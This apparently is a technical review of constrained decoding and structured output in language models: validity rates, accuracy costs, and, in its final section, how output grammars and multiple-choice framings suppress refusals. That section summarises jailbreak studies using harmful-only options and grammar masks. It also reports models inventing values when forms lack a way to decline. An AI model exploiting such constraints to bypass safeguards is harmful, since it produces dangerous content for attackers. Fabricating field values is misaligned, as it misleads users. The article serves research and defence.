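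*StructEval*, by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, tests text formats such as JSON in one part and judges the visual quality of what the model's code produces when rendered in the other. According to the press release, the models did reasonably well on text but struggled with images, video and websites. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that one output in four failed to parse, because outputs can also lose points for how they look, and a grammar can't fix a badly designed web page.

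StructEval also reflects an earlier generation of models than its publication date suggests. Yang and colleagues' example of a state-of-the-art model is o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, which had an average score of 75.58. The benchmark is useful evidence of how well models of that period wrote in many formats, but it can't establish how well enforcement works.

### Do recent models still need enforcement?

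Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 models with the schema given in the prompt but not enforced. On 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4 produced valid output 99.97% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 98.4%. The median model reached 97.5%, and the weakest, GPT-OSS-20B, 85.8%.

Validity dropped on harder material. It was 92.0% for GPT-5.4 and 88.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on text taken from scanned documents and other PDFs, and 86.9% and 95.6%, respectively, on meeting transcripts. Singh and colleagues limited each output to 2,048 tokens, so truncation may explain some of these failures. *SO-Bench*, which gives models images rather than extracted text, also finds that leading models have persistent trouble producing accurate output that matches the schema.

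Singh and colleagues then repeated the meeting test on three models with the provider enforcing the schema. There were only 115 transcripts.

| Model | Valid, schema in prompt only | Valid, schema also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% |

Both Gemini models improved by almost 10 points, but GPT-5.4 got worse by about 6, or roughly seven transcripts. None of the three reached 100%, which again suggests truncation or parts of the schema that the provider didn't enforce. The results show that turning on a provider's enforcement feature doesn't guarantee valid output in practice, but the sample is too small to show that enforcement harms GPT-5.4. The study comes from JigsawStack, whose own model was among the 21.

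*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) uses schemas from about 9 million logged requests, made in mid-2025, to a popular open-source tool for extracting data from websites. In those logs, 93% of the responses were valid. In a smaller, more varied selection from the logs, where most responses came from GPT-4o-mini, validity fell from 98% to 20% for the most deeply nested schemas. Some failures in the selection occurred because the tool had fetched an error page or the reply had been cut off, not because the model misunderstood the format.

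Brach and colleagues sent 2,761 of these tasks to two newer models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, through the providers' structured-output modes with the strict setting switched off. GPT-5.6 produced valid output 98.8% of the time and Claude 98.3%. GPT-5.6's rate fell from 99.6% on the simplest schemas to 84.4% on the 32 most complex.

With Claude, schema enforcement was often unavailable for the complex schemas where it would seem most useful. The provider rejected 245 of the requests, mostly because the schema was too large or used an unsupported feature. Excluding rate-limited calls, it rejected 4.5% of the simplest schemas and 91% of the most complex. When it accepted the schema, 99.9% of the outputs were valid. After a rejection, Brach and colleagues' program resent the request in a plain JSON mode that doesn't enforce a schema. Claude still produced valid output for all 32 of the most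 complex schemas, although 29 of them had been rejected. This may be luck, given so few cases, and Claude's output was valid for only 91.2% of the next most complex group.

The provider allowed only 20 grammar compilations a minute, and 1,459 of Claude's calls exceeded that limit because the test sent 16 requests at a time. An application that builds a new schema for every request could run into the same limit, but one that reuses a few schemas probably wouldn't. ScrapeGraphAI, the company behind the tool, funded the study and employs several of its authors.

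Recent leading models rarely need enforcement to produce valid output on simple schemas. Enforcement still helps when failures would have serious consequences or the schema is moderately complex, as long as the provider accepts the schema. Neither study includes a large comparison of the same leading model with and without strict enforcement, so the exact gain is uncertain.

These models have much more trouble producing correct values than valid format. In Singh and colleagues' test on Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4's output was almost always valid, but only 48.6% of its records were right in every field. The scoring was strict, and counted "United States" as wrong where the reference answer was "American". Even so, the best model on that test got about 17% of the individual values wrong.

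### Why small failure rates matter in a chain

An agent may make dozens of tool calls to finish one task, so even a 1% failure rate per call adds up. If each call is valid with probability p and failures are independent, all n calls are valid with probability pⁿ. For 50 calls at 99% validity, that is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

| Validity per call | 10 calls | 50 calls | 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% (GPT-4o in OpenAI's test, without enforcement) | 48% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
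| 98.8% (GPT-5.6 in Brach and colleagues' test) | 89% | 55% | 9% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Real failures aren't independent. Brach and colleagues' results suggest they cluster on complex schemas, so an agent with simple tools should do better than the table implies, while one with a single very complicated tool may fail at the same call every time.

Checking and retrying can recover most of the loss when failures are random. If the program catches every invalid call and retries it once, a 1% failure rate falls to 0.01%, and all 50 calls succeed about 99.5% of the time. This adds only one request per hundred calls. Enforcement has a clearer advantage when a model keeps making the same mistake, as the smallest Gemma model apparently did in Li and colleagues' test.

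If 5% of valid calls contain a wrong value, which neither method catches, the probability that all 50 are correct is only about 8%.

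## What does the constraint cost in accuracy?

Constrained decoding can lower accuracy on tasks that need several steps of reasoning, such as mathematics problems, but it often raises accuracy when the model picks from a fixed list. The losses occur mainly because masking one token at a time can favour valid outputs to which the model assigns low probability, and because a strict format can prevent the model from writing out its reasoning before it answers. Letting the model reason in ordinary text before the constrained part reduces the loss but doesn't always remove it.

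### Why masking distorts the model's choice

Suppose a model starts its output with either A, which has a probability of 0.9, or B, which has 0.1. The grammar allows both, but only one continuation after each. The model gives the valid continuation a probability of 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B.

| Valid output | Probability before masking | Share of all valid outputs | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
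| Starts with A | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| Starts with B | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 91% | 10% |

With a mask, 90% of outputs start with A, but if the software ran the model without a mask and discarded every invalid output, 91% of the remaining outputs would start with B. The mask blocks nothing at the first step because both tokens can still lead to valid output, so the model usually picks A. At the second step, the mask leaves only one continuation, and because the software never goes back to change the first token, the model has to write that continuation even though it gave it only a 1% chance.

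The masking formula explains the size of the error. At each step it divides by Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens, so an output's final probability is its original probability divided by every Z along the way. Z is 1 at the first step for both outputs. At the second step it is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, which turns 0.009 into 0.9 and 0.09 into 0.1. Dividing by a small Z therefore raises the share of outputs that the model was unlikely to complete validly. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker et al., 2026) derives the same relationship but argues the opposite, that it pushes the model towards openings that are easy to keep valid.

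Tokens that every valid output shares, such as the opening bracket of a JSON object, don't cause this distortion. They contribute the same Z to every output, so the outputs' relative probabilities don't change. They can still reduce accuracy, because the model may do worse when it continues from an opening it might never have generated.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, proposed a way to correct the distortion. Their aim is to choose among valid outputs in the proportions the model itself would give them, which is 91% for B in the example. To do this, the software needs to know, for each possible next token v, how likely the model is to end up with a valid output if it continues freely from there. They call this probability expected future grammaticality. If c(v) stands for it, the corrected probability is:

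q*(v) = p(v) · c(v) / Σ_u p(u) · c(u)

The sum runs over all tokens u. In the example, c(A) is 0.01 and c(B) is 0.9, so B's probability is 91%. An ordinary mask in effect sets c to 1 for every allowed token, however unlikely a valid ending is after that token.

Calculating c exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is impractical for most grammars. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, instead estimates c from earlier samples. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that the estimate starts too high and falls as sampling uncovers invalid continuations. In the example, both estimates start at 1, and the first sample probably begins with A. ASAp then finds that 99% of the probability after A leads to invalid text, so it lowers c(A) to 0.01. On the next sample, B has a probability of about 0.92, which settles at 0.91 once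 ASAp has explored B too.

According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), ASAp can be slow because it has to discover each error before excluding it. It works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, but the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the length of the output. When it does, ASAp is little faster than rejection sampling, which generates complete outputs and discards the invalid ones. Rejection sampling would need about ten attempts per valid output even in the two-token example.

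In tests on code generation and language tasks, Park and colleagues found that ASAp often produced outputs with a higher probability under the model than ordinary constrained decoding did. This shows that the correction works as intended, but it doesn't establish that the outputs were more accurate, because a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

### The dispute over reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence of an accuracy loss. It compared free text with three ways of getting formatted output: asking for the format in the prompt, switching on JSON mode, and letting the model answer in free text and then converting the answer. Most tests used five models and nine variations of the prompt. The tasks included solving school maths problems, joining the last letters of several names, and choosing a medical diagnosis from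 a list of 49 diseases. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

| Task and model | Free text | JSON requested in prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Last letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Last letters, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
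| Diagnosis, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| Diagnosis, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning, and that stricter restrictions generally do more harm. They also concluded that restrictions can help with classification, and suggest that this is because limiting the possible answers prevents mistakes in choosing one.

At least for GPT-3.5, the collapse on the last-letter puzzle happened because every JSON-mode response put the answer before the reasoning, too late for the reasoning to improve the answer. JSON mode doesn't control the order of the fields, but a schema-enforcing engine can.

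Some of the other losses came from malformed output, which a mask would have prevented. When the prompt specified a JSON schema, Claude 3 Haiku scored 63 points lower on the mathematics problems than in free text, and Llama scored 26 points lower. 60% of Claude's JSON answers and 23% of Llama's failed to parse, so parsing errors could explain most of the drop for those two models. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors weren't the main cause of the losses, and GPT-3.5's results support this, since it had almost no such errors.

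Tam and colleagues also tried OpenAI's schema enforcement with GPT-4o-mini. Compared with free text, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.7% in mathematics and from 82.9% to 81.8% in tracking shuffled objects, but rose from 83.1% to 86.1% on the last-letters task. All three changes are smaller than the typical variation between prompts.

In November 2024, .txt, the company behind the Outlines library, published Kurt's reply, *Say What You Mean*. He mainly objected that the prompts weren't comparable. One prompt for JSON mode told Llama to use a tool without describing the tool, mentioning JSON or naming the fields. Kurt also criticised the use of a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract the answers. For one set of Llama's recorded free-text answers, measured accuracy was 35% when a strict text pattern extracted the answers, 57% when Claude did, and 61% with a broader set of patterns. The free-text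 score therefore depends heavily on how the answers are extracted.

Kurt then repeated the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B, using the same prompt with and without a mask. For the last-letter puzzle, the prompt included a worked example, and the schema put a reasoning field of up to 250 characters before a four-letter answer. The constrained model did slightly better on all three tasks. Independent checks are important here because .txt sells structured-generation technology and had already reported gains on all eight models it tested in *Structured Generation Improves LLM performance*.

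The following month, Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, pointed out that Kurt's prompt asked for JSON on two of the tasks even without the mask, so Kurt had measured the effect of enforcing JSON rather than the effect of using it instead of prose. Castillo let the unconstrained model answer in plain text and also tested GPT-4o-mini. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers without the constraint, then with it.

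| Test | Mathematics | Last letters | Shuffled objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurt, Llama 3 8B | 77 → 78 | 73 → 77 | 41 → 44 |
| Castillo, Llama 3 8B | 80 → 79 | 74 → 78 | 43 → 44 |
| Castillo, GPT-4o-mini, no worked examples | 94 → 93 | 87 → 87 | 95 → 90 |
| Castillo, GPT-4o-mini, three worked examples | 94 → 93 | 92 → 93 | 93 → 66 |

Castillo's results support Kurt on Llama, but GPT-4o-mini lost 5 points on shuffled objects without examples and 27 points with them. The mask probably didn't cause the larger drop, because accuracy fell about as far with the same examples when nothing enforced the schema (63% in JSON mode and 70% through function calling). The JSON format or the examples are more likely causes.

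Kurt was right that poor prompts explain much of what Tam and colleagues found. But his broader claim that structured generation doesn't hurt performance is too strong. He tested one model in his reply, and Castillo found an exception on the second model he tried.

### Separating the prompt from the mask

Reddy and colleagues separated the two effects on MATH500, a set of 500 problems harder than the school mathematics above. They tested six models from the Llama and Qwen families with a plain prompt, with a prompt that described a JSON schema, and with the schema prompt plus a mask from XGrammar. The schema had a list of reasoning steps followed by the answer. The table's third column comes from their main results, which count an answer only if it is both correct and valid.

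| Parameters | Plain prompt, correct | Schema in prompt, correct | Schema in prompt, correct and valid | Schema in prompt and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 3 billion | 54.2% | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| 7 billion | 71.4% | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| 8 billion | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| 14 billion | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

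Describing the schema lowered accuracy by at most about 5 points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 9 to 28. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the mask causes most of the loss. The schema had a field for reasoning before the answer, so including one wasn't enough to prevent the loss.

For a program that can only read valid JSON, however, the mask causes almost no loss in accuracy. Without the mask, the largest model solved 70.8% of the problems, but only 47.0% of its outputs were both correct and valid, compared with 47.6% with the mask. The results for the other models are similarly close. On the easier school mathematics problems, the mask raised the share of correct and valid answers for five of the six models and lowered it only for the largest.

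The mask therefore seems to replace many correct answers in broken JSON with wrong answers in valid JSON. This can harm a program that would have detected the broken JSON and retried, but accepts the wrong answer. Mathematical notation may make the problem worse because it often uses backslashes, which have a special meaning inside JSON strings.

### Drafting before the constraint

Reddy and colleagues propose draft-conditioned constrained decoding as a remedy. The model first drafts an answer in free text, with no mask. The software then adds this draft to the prompt, and the same model or a smaller one writes the final output under the constraint.

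One example is the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81 with a schema that has only an answer field. Under the constraint, the model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1 and only the first step of the solution. With a draft to copy from, it correctly answered 14. The draft also makes the model more likely to choose the tokens that the format requires, which increases Z and reduces the distortion. For the 1-billion-parameter model on MATH500, the average Z rose from 0.46 to 0.82.

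Drafting improved on ordinary constrained decoding for every model and all four datasets. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for the smallest model and from 86.4% to 95.2% for the largest. On MATH500, the largest model improved from 47.6% to 58.6%, still well below the 76.0% it reached in free text. Across the six models, drafting recovered between a third and three quarters of the accuracy lost relative to the plain prompt.

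The second step causes much of the remaining loss. In the four models that Reddy and colleagues checked for this, only 73% to 84% of correct drafts led to a correct final output. The second step almost never corrected a wrong draft.

Drafting needs a second generation, but in these tests it added only about 13% to the time the 7-billion-parameter model took with ordinary constrained decoding. With the same total limit of 900 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 32.2% with drafting and 28.6% without, so the improvement doesn't come only from writing more tokens.

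Tam and colleagues tested a similar method in 2024, in which the model converted its free-text answer into the required format without a mask. Most models scored almost the same as with free text alone, though conversion errors slightly lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy. The test problems were easier than MATH500 and the schemas had only two fields, so converting the answers was probably easier too.

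### When the schema blocks a tool call

A constraint can also reduce accuracy by preventing the model from looking up the information it needs. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, noticed this in an agent their company had deployed. The agent had tools for finding outside information and a JSON schema for its final answer. With both enabled, it stopped calling the tools, even when the task required them, and produced well-formed answers without outside data. When the developers disabled only the schema, the agent called the tools again.

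Li and colleagues reproduced the problem in several families of open-weight models and traced it to the mask. These models start a tool call with a special tag. The serving software enforced the answer schema from the first token, so the output had to start as a JSON object. The mask therefore blocked the tag, and the model could not call a tool, however likely it was to do so without the mask.

They also hypothesize that models may prioritize the schema over other goals, but the mask alone is enough to explain the missing calls.

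Their remedy uses two passes. The model first calls its tools without the schema, and the software then applies the schema to the final answer. This restored the tool calls and kept the format guarantee. A grammar that allowed either a tool call or a final answer at the start should also work, if the serving software supports it. The name "constraint tax" comes from earlier research on the loss of answer quality, but the loss of tool calls is a different kind of failure. Tests that check tool use and structured output separately would miss it, because each feature works on its own.

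### Training under the constraint

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead of the decoding method. It gives an example of how a mask can lead a model to the wrong meaning. The model's most likely words, "great" and "huge", aren't in the grammar, so it picks "real" and then produces "real disaster", when the correct meaning was closer to "major success".

GrammarRL trains the model to produce better openings. For each input, the model writes three outputs under the constraint, and a search adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output on how likely it is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from it. The second score penalises vague outputs that would fit almost any input. Training makes the outputs with above-average scores more likely. This training needs no correct answers written by people.

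Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks: translating English into a written notation for sign language, classifying scientific abstracts, and finding names in text. On scales from 0 to 100, scores were on average 9.8 points higher than when the untrained model chose the most likely allowed token at each step. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 61.1 to 75.4 on translation, from 47.8 to 56.0 on classification, and from 75.2 to 78.7 on finding names.

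For names, however, beam search did better without any training. It keeps several possible beginnings of the output and compares their total probabilities. This raised the same model's score to 85.7, so choosing one token at a time had missed better valid outputs. Beam search takes more computation for every request, while a trained model runs at normal speed but needs retraining whenever the grammar changes.

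The study also gives some evidence on whether correcting the A-and-B distortion improves accuracy. Two of the sampling methods tested on the smallest model drew ten outputs and chose among them by reconstruction score, but only one also corrected for the effect of the mask. The correction raised scores by 2.3 points on names and 1.2 on classification, but lowered them by 4.4 on translation. Matching the model's own probabilities more closely therefore does not reliably give better answers, at least with a model this small.

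Tuccio and colleagues didn't compare their results with unconstrained output, so they can't say how much the constraint had lowered accuracy in the first place. They also trained each version only once, and another training run could give somewhat different scores.

### Which tasks lose and which gain?

Structured output is most likely to improve accuracy on tasks with a short answer from a known list. Tam and colleagues' diagnosis results are the clearest example, and Kurt and Castillo both accept that structured output helps with classification. It also helps with data extraction when a small model gets the values right but the structure wrong, as in the tests described in the previous section. But in Tam and colleagues' test on sorting financial texts into five categories, JSON mode lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 60.3% to 54.8%.

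The constraint is most likely to reduce accuracy on multi-step reasoning, and the loss is worst when the answer comes before the reasoning. For simple problems, putting a reasoning field before the answer usually prevents this, although GPT-4o-mini's results on shuffled objects are an exception. For harder problems, such as those in MATH500, the model does better if its reasoning is unconstrained. A model that writes out its reasoning before its final answer may get the same benefit automatically, provided the software constrains only the answer.

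These accuracy tests used open models with at most 14 billion parameters and commercial models from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the loss in today's leading models is uncertain.

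## Why can an output constraint stop a model from refusing?

A model usually refuses in ordinary sentences, which a strict output format often doesn't allow. If the format allows no output that declines the request, the probability of a refusal is zero, however likely it would be without the constraint. The model then produces something else in the required format. That output may be harmful, invented or harmless, depending on the values the format allows and what the model has learned to do within it.

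### How a mask excludes refusals

Safety training relies largely on examples. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) describes a common method, adding training data that pairs unsafe prompts with refusals or safe answers, and reports that it blocks over 95% of unsafe prompts on some standard tests. These examples teach a model how to reply in a conversation, but not necessarily which value to put in a JSON field when the request is harmful.

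If a grammar allows no string that declines a request, every refusal contains at least one token that the mask blocks, so the model can't refuse. The digits-only mask in the invoice example blocked the sentence about the missing total in the same way.

More training in conversational refusals may not help, because the mask discards any probability this training adds to them. The result depends on how the model divides its remaining probability between harmful and harmless outputs in the required format. The table shows two invented models that both refuse a harmful request 98% of the time in chat. For simplicity, it leaves out the distortion from masking one token at a time.

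| Output | Model A, no mask | Model A, mask | Model B, no mask | Model B, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in a sentence | 98% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| Harmless valid output | 1% | 50% | 1.98% | 99% |
| Harmful valid output | 1% | 50% | 0.02% | 1% |

Both models would look safe in an ordinary test, with harmful-response rates of 1% and 0.02%. With the mask, model A gives a harmful answer half the time. Model B has learned to give harmless answers in the required format, such as an empty list, so its harmful-response rate rises much less when the mask removes its refusals. But if the format has no harmless value, model B has only harmful outputs left.

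If a schema allows only true-or-false values or a fixed list of values, the model has nowhere to write a refusal. Many schemas do leave room for one because they include a free-text field, such as the name in a contact record, where the model could write that it can't help. But the model has to write a bracket and a field name first, and its safety training may have less effect at that point than at the start of a normal reply.

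Masking can also force a refusal. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a system in which a separate model judges each input. If that model judges the input harmful, the software constrains the opening tokens to a refusal template, which makes the probability of refusing 1.

### Safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that safety training depends on how a reply begins. ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, chose it as one of three outstanding papers. Qi and colleagues tested small versions of Llama 2 and Gemma on 330 harmful requests. The chat version of Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

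The researchers then tested the base versions of the same models, which had no safety training. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and Gemma's to 85.4%. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Safety training can therefore make a model appear safe by changing little more than how its replies begin.

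To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model at every token of a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

D = Σ_v p(v) · log( p(v) / b(v) )

Here p(v) is the probability the chat model gives to token v, and b(v) is the probability the base model gives it. D is zero if both models give every token the same probability. D was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so safety training had changed the opening of a reply far more than the rest.

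Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training may not teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful reply. People who write training examples don't naturally write replies that start to give harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model is scored on its own replies, and one that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the training has little chance to penalise what would come after one.

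As a result, the chat model became much more likely to give harmful content when its reply didn't begin with a refusal. Llama 2 did so 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens. Further training on replies that recover from a harmful start cut the five-token figure to 2.8%.

A JSON schema also prevents the usual opening of a refusal, because the output has to start with a curly bracket. However, the fixed openings in this experiment came from harmful answers, so the model had harmful text to continue. A bracket doesn't provide any, so the effect of a schema could be much smaller. Qi and colleagues didn't test grammars, and their models had about 7 billion parameters and are now more than two years old.

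More recent research suggests that the problem persists. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that between tokens 20 and 100 of a harmful response, a standard training method suppressed unsafe tokens only about a third as strongly as one that works in stages. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal state separates harmful from harmless text more clearly as a response gets longer. This signal is much weaker at the tokens the model writes than at the special tokens researchers insert, which normally mark the start of the model's turn. A model can therefore carry information that a response is harmful without acting on it.

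### Forms that have no value for "I don't know"

The same problem affects honest users whose output formats give the model no way to decline. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) asked 13 models how people had reacted to a social-media post. The models saw the post's like and reply counts but not the text of any reply, so any description of the reaction was invented. Each model answered in prose, in a JSON format with a value for insufficient evidence, and in a JSON format without one. The table shows how often some of the models invented a reaction.

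| Model | Prose | JSON with an "insufficient evidence" value | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 92% | 98% | 100% |

The clearest case is GPT-5.5, which almost always answered in prose that there was no evidence but invented a reaction every time the form had no value for that answer. Usman concludes more broadly that the form itself causes hallucination, but the evidence is weaker for most of the other models because they usually invented a reaction in prose too. Three small open models invented one in every trial in all three formats.

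These tests put the schema in the prompt but didn't enforce it, so a model could still break the format. Haiku did so in all 40 trials without the extra value, and Opus in 39 of 53, by explaining in prose why they couldn't fill in the form. In a similar test with untranscribed customer-support calls, Opus instead returned a small JSON object of its own design stating that the data were insufficient. A mask would have blocked both the prose explanations and the JSON object, because neither matched the schema.

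The support-call test also shows why the type of field matters. GPT-5.5 had to pick the customer's mood from a fixed list and invented one in all 20 trials. It also had to supply a quotation, but that field accepted any text, so it wrote that no quotation was available and never invented one.

Usman repeated the social-media test with a true mask on five open models. When no value for insufficient evidence was available, the models invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of trials. This was almost automatic, because any completed output had to name a sentiment. With the value added, all five models still invented a reaction every time. They used the value 12 times in 200 trials, but only to rate how controversial the post was, after making up the sentiment, themes and a sample reaction.

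These five models had invented a reaction in at least 82% of their prose answers, so the test can't show how a mask affects a model that doesn't normally invent one. It does show that an extra value helps little if the model gives it a low probability, as with null in the invoice example. Usman worked alone and used artificial posts and tickets, but a program scored the JSON answers by checking the fields, so those results don't depend on a judge's opinion.

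Models also pick wrong answers from a list when they are explicitly allowed to abstain. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions. They told nine models to abstain if no option was right and warned them that they would lose a point for a wrong choice. The models still chose a wrong option in 9.9% to 52.2% of their usable responses, including 11.6% for GPT-5 and 20.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

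Lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of these errors. Even on questions they had answered correctly in every earlier run, GPT-5 chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19.4% of the time. Changing the penalty had little effect, but the wording of the instruction mattered. Gemini 3.0 Flash's error rate on such questions was 31.2% when the prompt mentioned only the penalty and 9.1% when it also mentioned that there might be no valid option.

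Some evaluation rules encourage models to fill gaps. If a model can't find the value for a required field and the schema gives no default, a prompt in *SO-Bench* tells it to use the first value on the list, or a placeholder such as # for text. The model may use null only where the schema allows it. If a list of moods began with "positive", a document with no evidence of mood would be labelled positive. *ExtractBench* (2026) instead counts a value as a hallucination if the correct answer is null. A model that does well under one rule could therefore do badly under the other.

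### Multiple-choice questions with only harmful answers

In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse less often when asked to choose between harmful options. They wrote 300 questions in Chinese, 60 each on public disorder, deception, violence, fraud and invasion of privacy, and translated them into English. Each question asked how to do something harmful and gave four harmful options.

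They tested 14 models with seven versions of every question. The simplest was an open question. The others added four answer options and then increasingly explicit instructions to choose one, explain the choice and give further detail. The table shows harmful-response rates for six models. "Highest" means the version with the highest rate for that model, and the last column shows the effect of adding a fifth option, to refuse.

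| Model | Chinese, open question | Chinese, highest | English, open question | English, highest | English, with a refusal option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 5.7% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.7% | 65.7% | 1.7% | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 72.3% | 1.3% | 96.7% | 6.7% |
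| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3% | 78.0% | 5.3% | 70.0% | 64.7% |

Five of these models looked almost equally safe when asked the open question, with rates between 0% and 1.7%, but their highest rates ranged from 1.7% to 96.7%. As with models A and B above, a low rate in chat doesn't show what a model does when a refusal doesn't fit the task.

Adding a refusal option greatly reduced harmful answers from every model in the table except Llama. GPT-4o's rate, for example, fell from 34.3% to 1.3%. The four harmful options were still there, so the harmful text alone can't explain the high rates seen without the refusal option. Llama chose the refusal option only 2.0% of the time and refused in its own words another 33.3% of the time. It had apparently not learned to treat a listed option as a way to refuse, but a small amount of extra training on this kind of question eliminated its harmful answers in a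 pilot test.

However, the constraint in this study was in the prompt, and no mask prevented the models from refusing. The results show that a request for a choice can make a model less likely to refuse, but they don't measure what happens when refusing is impossible. A safety instruction placed before the question cut GPT-4o's English rate from 34.3% to 1.3%. Under a mask, such an instruction can change which allowed output a model picks, but it can't make the model produce an output that the mask blocks.

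The strength of the instructions also varied with the format. When the Chinese prompt listed the options without an instruction to choose, GPT-4o's rate was 1.3%. It rose to 21.7% with an instruction to choose, and to 31.0% with an instruction to choose and explain. DeepSeek's rate rose from 4.3% to 56.0% and then 72.3%. For these models, the instruction to choose therefore mattered much more than the list of options.

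For many models, the rate fell again when the prompt asked for a concrete procedure. Qwen3-Max's rate fell from 65.7% to 20.3% on the Chinese questions. A likely reason is that a request for a procedure looks more like the open requests that models learn to refuse, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't isolate a single cause.

In further tests, removing the options but still asking for an explanation reduced GPT-4o's Chinese rate from 31.0% to 8.7%. In four models, replacing the harmful options with harmless ones reduced the share of answers with detailed harmful content from 26.7–71.0% to at most 2.0%. The models still usually chose an option, so the multiple-choice format was safe as long as it included a safe answer. Harmful options also supply ideas that the model can expand on, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

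The low figures for GPT-5 apply only to the questions that people wrote. Chen and colleagues also had three models generate 900 more questions in Chinese. On those that GPT-5 wrote, GPT-5's rate reached 82.7% and Claude Sonnet 4's reached 99.7%. The models also answered the open versions of these questions more often, with GPT-5's rate at 5.3%, compared with 0.3% on the human-written Chinese questions, so many of them may be closer to the border between harmful and acceptable. The high rates are therefore hard to compare with those in the table, but they show that GPT-5's resistance depends on the questions.

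### Attack studies that used a true mask

Two other studies tested attacks on models whose output was constrained during decoding. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) reports that an attacker who controls the output format can use it to bypass safety training. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) makes a similar claim about requests for malicious code. It counts an attack as successful if the code carries out even part of the harmful request.

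Both studies concern true masking, which the multiple-choice research didn't test. In both, someone chooses the constraint to cause harm, so the results don't apply directly to an ordinary form whose author forgot to include a way to decline.

### How much risk does this add?

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers already control how it generates text. Qi and colleagues point out that these users can choose the start of a reply, and they can also retrain the model. In one of the researchers' tests, brief retraining on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's harmful-response rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. A grammar engine is more convenient for these users, but it lets them do little that they couldn't already do.

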